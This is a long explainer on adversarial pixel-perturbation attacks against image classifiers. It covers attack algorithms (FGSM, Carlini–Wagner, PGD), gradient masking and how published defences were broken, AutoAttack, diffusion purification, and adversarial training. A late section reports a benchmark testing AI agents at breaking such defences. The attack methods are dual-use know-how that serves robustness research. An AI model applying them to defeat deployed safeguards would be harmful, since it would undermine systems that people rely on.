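# Why imperceptible changes to a single image fool robust vision classifiers less often, and what attackers try instead

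## What an imperceptible perturbation attack is and how its success is measured

An imperceptible perturbation attack makes an image classifier fail by changing the pixels of a single image by amounts too small for a person to notice. The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately made or altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person still sees the right answer. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to optical illusions for machines. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) introduces the subject with a well-known classroom example in which a network labels a photograph of a pig an airliner after someone adds faint noise to it, even though the pig looks the same as before.

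The idea is older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early cases to 1988 work by Kearns and Li and 2004 studies on evading spam filters. It credits the term "adversarial examples" to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that deep neural networks for images were also vulnerable. Battista Biggio's group independently found a similar method that year.

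### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for models trained on the larger ImageNet collection, is a list of 150,528 numbers.

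A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. The function has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The training program computes a loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high score and high when it does not. It then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

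An attacker can run the same machinery the other way. As Mądry and colleagues set it out, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the weights and δ for the perturbation, that is, the list of changes to the colour values. The attacker then looks for

max loss(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in Δ

where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The gradient now has one slope per colour value instead of one per weight, and it shows which values to raise and which to lower so that the loss climbs. Attack algorithms differ mainly in how they use those slopes and how many steps they take.

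### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

That formula depends on Δ and on who is doing the maximising. Researchers specify both in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody can say what would count as breaking the defence.

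*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the model must output a specific wrong label the attacker has chosen. For a picture of a pig, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than "pig". A targeted attack, which is harder, might require the label "airliner".

Attackers may know everything about the target model or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals, so they compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target, which it often does. Other attackers send the target many queries and work from its answers. Most evaluations of defences assume the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues base this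 assumption on the long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They also ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test, because a stock attack may fail against a new defence for reasons unrelated to real robustness.

An attack needs a limit on what the attacker may change. Without one, the attacker could paste a photograph of an airliner over the pig, and the label "airliner" would then be correct. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed under a norm (a mathematical measure of size).

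### What a budget of 8/255 permits

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Researchers usually rescale colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale becomes 1/255. This budget lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range, as long as the result stays between 0 and 255. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Each value can change independently, so the attacker has up to 17 choices for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and can pick the combination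 that is worst for the classifier.

The ℓ2 norm permits large changes to individual colour values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, sets an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by 127 steps, while the ℓ∞ budget allows only 8. Moving all 3,072 values by 8 steps stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. A model that is robust under one norm is therefore not necessarily robust under the other. *RobustBench* also halves the ℓ∞ budget to 4/255 for ImageNet, so scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable.

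### Small is not the same as invisible

Croce and colleagues use budgets that earlier researchers chose so that an image's true label should stay the same under any change within the budget. This requirement is weaker than invisibility, and a norm only approximates either one. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives simple examples of norms failing to match perception. A slight rotation of a photograph is almost impossible to notice, yet it changes so many pixel values that the distance between the two images is large. A change with a small norm can also greatly alter what a person perceives, because the norm weights all pixels equally, while people notice changes to some pixels more than others.

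The budget at which people notice a perturbation differs between experiments. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people who judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly when the budget was 1/255 or 2/255, recognised a majority of the altered images from 4/255, and recognised over 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand, and four in five of the images were altered, so the figures probably overstate what a casual viewer would notice. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers who compared original and altered photographs of faces did no better than chance at 4/255. They picked the altered one 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% of the time at 16/255.

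Other results point to a higher threshold. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of altered images at a budget of 8 steps and 42% at 16. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six US election security experts accepted 16/255 as imperceptible after looking at physical copies of the attacked images. Part of the variation must come from the pattern of the noise. A second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks* compared four attack methods at the same budget of 16 steps. People picked out 84% of the images from the most conspicuous method but only about 30% from each of the two least conspicuous.

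Some recent papers have dropped the word "imperceptible" for this reason. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures its 8/255 perturbations with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look. The average distance is 0.067, close to the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 from a near-lossless JPEG copy. The paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim that it is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, describes perturbations of 8/255 and above the same way.

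The subject of a picture usually remains recognisable under a budget of this size. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that people may still detect a change, but that with a suitable ε the original class remains the dominant signal. The perturbation can still influence people's judgements. For example, when participants were asked which of two altered copies of one image looked more like a cat, they were slightly more likely to choose the copy whose perturbation pushed networks towards "cat", at budgets as low as 2 steps.

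### Why random noise and poisoned data are different

Adversarial perturbations often look like photographic grain, but classifiers cope fairly well with random noise. The difference is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the small effects add up, and the output shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random noise of the same size pushes some terms up and others down, so most of the effect cancels. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the deliberate change moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random one, a factor of roughly the square root of 3,072.

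Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that noise in a random direction must typically be about √d times as large, in ℓ2 distance, as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a label, where d is the number of input values. The result holds for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundary, the surface separating one class from another, does not curve too sharply. Tests on deep networks agreed closely with it. An attacker confined to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum.

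Testing with random noise is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier resists attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

The attacks described here alter an image given to a trained model, and Vassilev and colleagues classify them as evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the finished classifier is faulty. Backdoor attacks do both, since the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an image to trigger the error.

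### Four measures of success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Dong and colleagues define the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of images the model classified correctly before the attack that it misclassifies afterward.

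If a model correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 test images when they are clean and 740 when they are attacked, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 74%. The attack succeeded on 200 of the 940 images the model had classified correctly, so its success rate is 21%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 26%, because that also counts the 60 images the model got wrong without an attack.

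This matters when comparing models. Suppose a second model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly when they are clean and 700 under attack. Its robust accuracy is 70%, lower than the first model's, even though the attack's success rate is also lower, at 100/800, or 12.5%. A falling success rate can reflect a model that makes more mistakes on clean images, so robust accuracy is the safer figure to follow over time.

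For targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Dong and colleagues calculate it over all test images, including those the classifier already got wrong before the attack. Papers differ in these conventions and in the attackers they assume. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences looks more robust can depend on the perturbation budget, and they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets.

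Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, but an attack tries only some of them. A better attack might fool the model on some of the 740 images that survived in the example. As Croce and colleagues explain, a robust accuracy found by attacking is an upper bound on the true figure, which is generally infeasible to compute exactly. Certified accuracy provides a lower bound. It is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. If such proofs covered 600 of the 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy would be between 60% and 74%.

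### The claim about robust models

The claim that imperceptible perturbations fool vision classifiers less often, and that attackers therefore do better with other methods, concerns robust classifiers only. These are models that someone has trained or built to keep their answers under perturbations within a stated budget. The claim has three premises:

1. Robust models withstand more of the perturbations within the budget than they used to.
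2. Of the perturbations that still fool them, a growing share also alter what people see.
3. Attackers gain by dropping the budget, or by no longer starting from a single given image.

Robust accuracy under strong adaptive attacks is the natural test of premise 1. Testing premise 2 requires human judges, because the standard measures are based on the assumption that an image keeps its label anywhere within the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions that assumption at 8/255. Suppose people no longer assigned 50 of the 200 broken images in the example to their original labels. The attack would then have produced 150 adversarial examples and 50 invalid adversarial images, but the usual success rate would still count all 200.

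Premise 3 does not follow from the other two. A classifier with 74% robust accuracy still misclassifies 26% of images under attack, so an attacker who needs only one success may see no reason to change methods. Whether the alternatives are worthwhile depends on how much effort they take and how often they work.

The claim does not cover undefended models, which are trained with no measure against adversarial examples. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, one such network classified 91.67% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none when they were attacked with a budget of 8/255.

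## How pixel attacks work and why early defences against them failed

Every pixel attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a trained classifier output a wrong label. The methods researchers developed between 2013 and 2020 differ in how they search. Most defences from those years made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them, so attacks failed at first, but improved versions succeeded.

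### From the smallest change to a single step

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. For an image x, a target label t and a classifier f, they wanted to

minimise ‖δ‖₂, such that f(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

An exact solution is hard to compute, because a network's output varies in complicated ways as the image changes. They therefore turned the condition on the label into a penalty and minimised

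c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that follows gradients. The constant c sets the price of a large change, and they searched over values of c until the result was both small and successful.

The method worked on every image and every network tested. It altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255. Many of the perturbations also worked on other networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations computed for one small network caused a second one to misclassify 20.3% of the images, while random noise of a larger average size caused no errors.

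A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long optimisation with one step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, which gives one slope per colour value, and keeps only the sign of each slope. The attacker then raises every value with a positive slope by ε and lowers every value with a negative slope by ε. Almost every colour value therefore changes by the full amount the ℓ∞ budget allows.

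Their best-known demonstration used a photograph that the GoogLeNet network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, a much larger ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of a quarter of the full pixel range is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

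### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the attack from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist, which is that many small changes add up, as they do in a linear model. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that raises a linear model's score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

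Suppose a linear model for CIFAR-10 pictures has 3,072 inputs, weights that all have size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255 per input. Changing one colour value by the full budget moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing every value by that amount, so that the effects all add up, moves it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the directions of the changes are random, a typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. A picture that sits 0.5 on the correct side of the model's threshold would therefore change label if all the changes pushed it towards the threshold, but almost certainly not if their directions were random. With the same weights and budget, the corresponding shifts for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels are about 47 when the effects add up and typically about 0.12 when the directions are random.

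Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because their designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. This would explain why such a crude attack works and why adversarial examples transfer between models. On the linear account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, whereas Szegedy's group had pictured rare pockets that random sampling seldom finds. The direction of the perturbation matters, rather than the exact point it reaches. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. The same reasoning suggests that one perturbation could work on many images.

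There is direct evidence against the assumption of linearity. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the output follows a straight line within each small region of inputs and changes slope at the border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the regions between an image and its gradient-sign version. It found that the two lie in different regions, whereas they would share one if the linear account were literally true. The network also changed slope more often along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption.

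Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found another mismatch. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations matched that gradient less closely. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its worst perturbation would never behave this way.

The linear account still has some support. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved step by step from images to their adversarial versions and found that the target class's score rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. These results are compatible, because a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight overall. The linear account explains well how thousands of tiny changes produce a large effect, but it is a poor guide to the worst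 perturbation within a budget. It also doesn't explain why networks learn weights that an attacker can exploit. A later explanation is that the perturbations carry real features that predict the label.

### Stronger searches

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change and improved the quantity that the attacker minimises:

‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

Here g compares the classes' logits, the scores that the network computes just before it converts them into probabilities. It is positive while some other class has a higher logit than the target class, and it reaches zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others. The attack tries different values of c and keeps the smallest one that produces the target label. A change of variables keeps every colour value within its valid range.

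Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for the objective function g, and the best found perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. In their comparison on ImageNet, the one-step gradient-sign attack pushed images into a randomly chosen class 2% of the time. A version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time, and their own attack succeeded every time. They could make the classifier give an image any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value, a difference of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

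Projected gradient descent (PGD) asks a different question. The attacker fixes the budget in advance and looks for the highest loss within it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. With an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. At step k it computes the gradient at the current image xₖ and moves every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. The attacker repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points.

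Suppose a colour value is originally 120, the budget is 8 and α is 2. The value can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the slope is positive, the first step moves it to 127. The second step would move it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. By then the other 3,071 values have also changed, and the slope for this one may have turned negative. If so, the third step lowers it to 126. The one-step attack cannot make such corrections because it computes the gradient only at the original image.

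PGD can still stop at a local peak, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, isolated peaks with a much higher loss. The finding gave them a reason to train networks on PGD examples.

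### When the gradient stops helping the attacker

All of these attacks need useful gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides or spoils those gradients, so the model looks robust when it is not.

A defence might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 118 and 118.1 both become 112. Since a tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, the gradient is zero, and PGD never moves from its starting point. But raising the value by 3, to 121, makes it round to 128. The classifier then receives a change of 16 steps, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget, so the defence may make the model easier to fool even though it stops PGD.

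An attack may therefore fail because there is no adversarial example within the budget, or because there is one that the attack did not find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to show that the defence can fail.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains one network, then trains a second of the same size to reproduce the first one's output probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant called the temperature, for example 100. The defender removes this division before deploying the second network. The defence appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

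Carlini and Wagner traced this result to rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The second network had learned to produce logits about 100 times as large as normal to make up for the division. Without the division, the probability of the predicted class was so close to 1, and the others so close to 0, that the computer usually rounded the gradient to zero. Their attack used the logits instead of the probabilities and succeeded on 100% of images.

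Distillation did force the attack to make somewhat larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to reach the easiest wrong class rose from 0.17 to 0.36, still below the limit of 0.5 that *RobustBench* later adopted. Dividing the logits by 100 again restored the gradients, but the one-step gradient-sign attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

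Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The team's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the threat models specified in the original papers.

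The authors describe three ways in which a defence can obfuscate gradients:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next because the defence alters the image or network at random. The attacker averages over many random draws.
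- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control as they pass through a very long computation. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through it.

Four of the seven defences fell to 0% accuracy under attack. Two others, both on CIFAR-10, kept 5% and 9%, and the seventh, which was only partially broken, kept 55% on the easier MNIST digits. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry's group, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

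Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

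None of these five signs should appear if the attack is working properly. An attacker with an unlimited budget, for instance, could replace the picture, so the attack should always succeed. Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence with none of the signs may still be masking its gradients, as Athalye's group had warned.

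By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though nearly every original paper had reported adaptive attacks. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Under these attacks, most of the defended models were no more accurate than a baseline model.

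Researchers testing new defences repeatedly reused attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to the new ones. They also used attacks that maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the model closer to a mistake. Several papers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the two were stronger together, but the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone because the training had used an attack that the defence had already severely weakened. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already found that an ensemble of weak defences gave little more protection than its individual members.

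Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate distinct ideas, not at random, so their result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless. They also say that some of the techniques might help in another form. The 2018 study covered nearly every eligible paper from one conference, so it is the better guide to how common the problem was. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that a published drop in attack success meant little at the time unless the researchers had tried hard to break their own defence.

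### AutoAttack and its blind spots

Designing a new attack for every defence takes expertise and makes defences hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Croce and Hein, introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning an attack badly.

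APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the usual training loss. APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on ratios between differences of logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves these ratios unchanged, so the trick behind defensive distillation would not affect this attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the other three attacks.

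AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Even if two attacks each leave a model with 60% accuracy, the combined figure is lower when they succeed on different images. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, recounts that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

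A fixed test cannot fully replace adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that *RobustBench* therefore lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

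*MeanSparse* (2024) describes a method that adds an operation to a model that has already gone through adversarial training. The operation blocks small variations in the network's internal signals around their average values. The paper claimed record robust accuracy, and the best version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. However, the operation is flat near the average, so small changes there produce no gradient. When testers replaced it with a smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse.

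Two other RobustBench entries show the same pattern. Each added a component to an existing robust model and scored higher against AutoAttack, but a more specific attack erased the gain.

| Added component | Robust accuracy of the original model | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
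| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

These corrections are much smaller than those of 2018, because the underlying networks are themselves robust and only the extra gain was illusory. Adversarial training can also mask gradients, though. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues which found that TRADES, a popular variant, does so under certain training settings.

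### Purifying images with diffusion models

Some more recent defences clean each image before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. DiffPure adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model removes the noise step by step. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

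This design is random, and its computation is so long that an exact gradient takes a great deal of memory. Athalye's group had warned about both features in 2018. The DiffPure paper argued that its results did not depend on gradient masking, because Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did worse than the full AutoAttack, but that rules out only one of the five warning signs.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) soon questioned the tests behind such claims. Most papers had treated replacing the purifier with a simple approximation as the strongest available attack. The approximation assumes that the purifier returns roughly the image it receives. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that this assumption fails because a diffusion model substantially alters even clean images, whereas blurring or JPEG compression leaves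 them nearly unchanged. The attacker's approximate gradient therefore no longer matches what the defence does.

As attackers computed better gradients, purification defences scored lower. *DiffAttack* (2023) beat the earlier adaptive attacks by a large margin. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and averaged over many random draws, and robust accuracy fell to between 41% and 46% in its tests of different purification settings on CIFAR-10. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues reported that purification collapses when the evaluation uses correct gradients and samples the randomness properly. According to Talluri, this held even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote, and a separate group confirmed the findings.

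Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that makes smooth changes across an image, which diffusion models find hard to remove. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced the robust accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0.0%. The attack limits the change with a measure of perceptual similarity instead of a norm, so this figure is not comparable with results at 8/255. *TARO* also presents a new purification defence that keeps 90.10% robust accuracy against the same attack. Given the record of purification defences, this result will be more informative once other researchers have tried to break the new one.

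### Can AI agents break defences?

Later attacks had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences by 2025, when Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether AI agents could break defences too. They gave each agent a description of a defence and the defence's code, and the agent had to produce images that defeated it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

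An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty came from research code, which is often badly documented. Giving the agent the published paper that had broken a defence did not help significantly, so not knowing the right attack was apparently not the main obstacle.

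These scores are from March 2025, for models several generations behind the current ones, so they probably understate what agents can do now. An agent that reliably broke the real defences would overturn the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks need a human expert. It would also let researchers find the flaws in a new defence with little effort before they publish it.

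## Adversarial training and how far it has cut attack success

Among defences without a proof of robustness, adversarial training has the best record against adaptive attacks. The defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with their one-step attack, and Mądry's group made it much more effective in 2017 by using PGD. Most leading robust classifiers since then have used some version of the PGD method.

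### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as

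min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over labelled images (x, y), and Δ is the set of perturbations that change no colour value by more than 8/255. The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the defender solves the outer minimisation. The attacker moves second, and can compute a new perturbation for whatever weights the defender has chosen. Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples would therefore do little to make the model robust, because those examples become less effective as the weights change.

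Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so defenders approximate it with PGD. The model's robustness therefore depends on how strong the attack is. If the attack is weak, the model can reach a low loss by making its gradients less useful to the attack instead of becoming robust.

### One training step

Bartoldson and colleagues took most of their settings from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. Each training step starts with a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images. The program attacks each image with PGD, which starts from a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255 and takes ten steps of 2/255. Together, these steps can move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

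Once the perturbed pictures are finished, the program computes the loss on them and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers that loss. It then discards the pictures and computes new perturbations for the next batch against the updated weights.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that all this makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model, which sorts thumbnails into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. By a common rule of thumb, training the first Llama language model with 7 billion parameters took about 4 × 10²².

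### The TRADES loss

A model that trains only on attacked pictures tends to get worse at unaltered ones. Many leading models therefore use TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to control this exchange:

loss = CE(p(x), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term rewards a correct answer on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. The attack used in training searches for the δ that makes this second term largest.

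A larger β therefore puts more weight on resisting the attack and less on getting unaltered pictures right.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several values of β on CIFAR-10 using a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how each patch relates to the others. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and fell to 70.69% at β = 6. The attack's success rate also fell, from 24.4% at β = 3 to 24.0% at β = 6, because clean accuracy dropped by more than robust accuracy did. Choosing between these two models by success rate alone would therefore favor the one with lower clean and robust accuracy.

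### Robust overfitting and generated images

Adversarial training can reduce robustness if it runs too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this pattern, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut to the learning rate, which sets the size of weight updates, and then falls significantly as training continues. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but not on new ones. One remedy is to stop early. Wang's group set aside 1,024 training images, measured robust accuracy on them after every pass through the data, and kept the best version of the model.

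More data is a better remedy, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Since 2021, researchers have added images from generative models, mainly diffusion models, which can produce millions of new images of the same ten classes.

RobustBench results for one architecture show the effect of adding generated pictures to the training data. WideResNet-70-16, a convolutional network with 70 layers that are 16 times the standard width, reached 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data in 2020. Two models from 2021 reached 64.20% with 1 million generated pictures and 66.10% with 100 million, a difference of 1.9 points. In 2023 Wang's group reached 70.69%, 4.6 points higher than the better 2021 model, with 50 million pictures from a better diffusion model.

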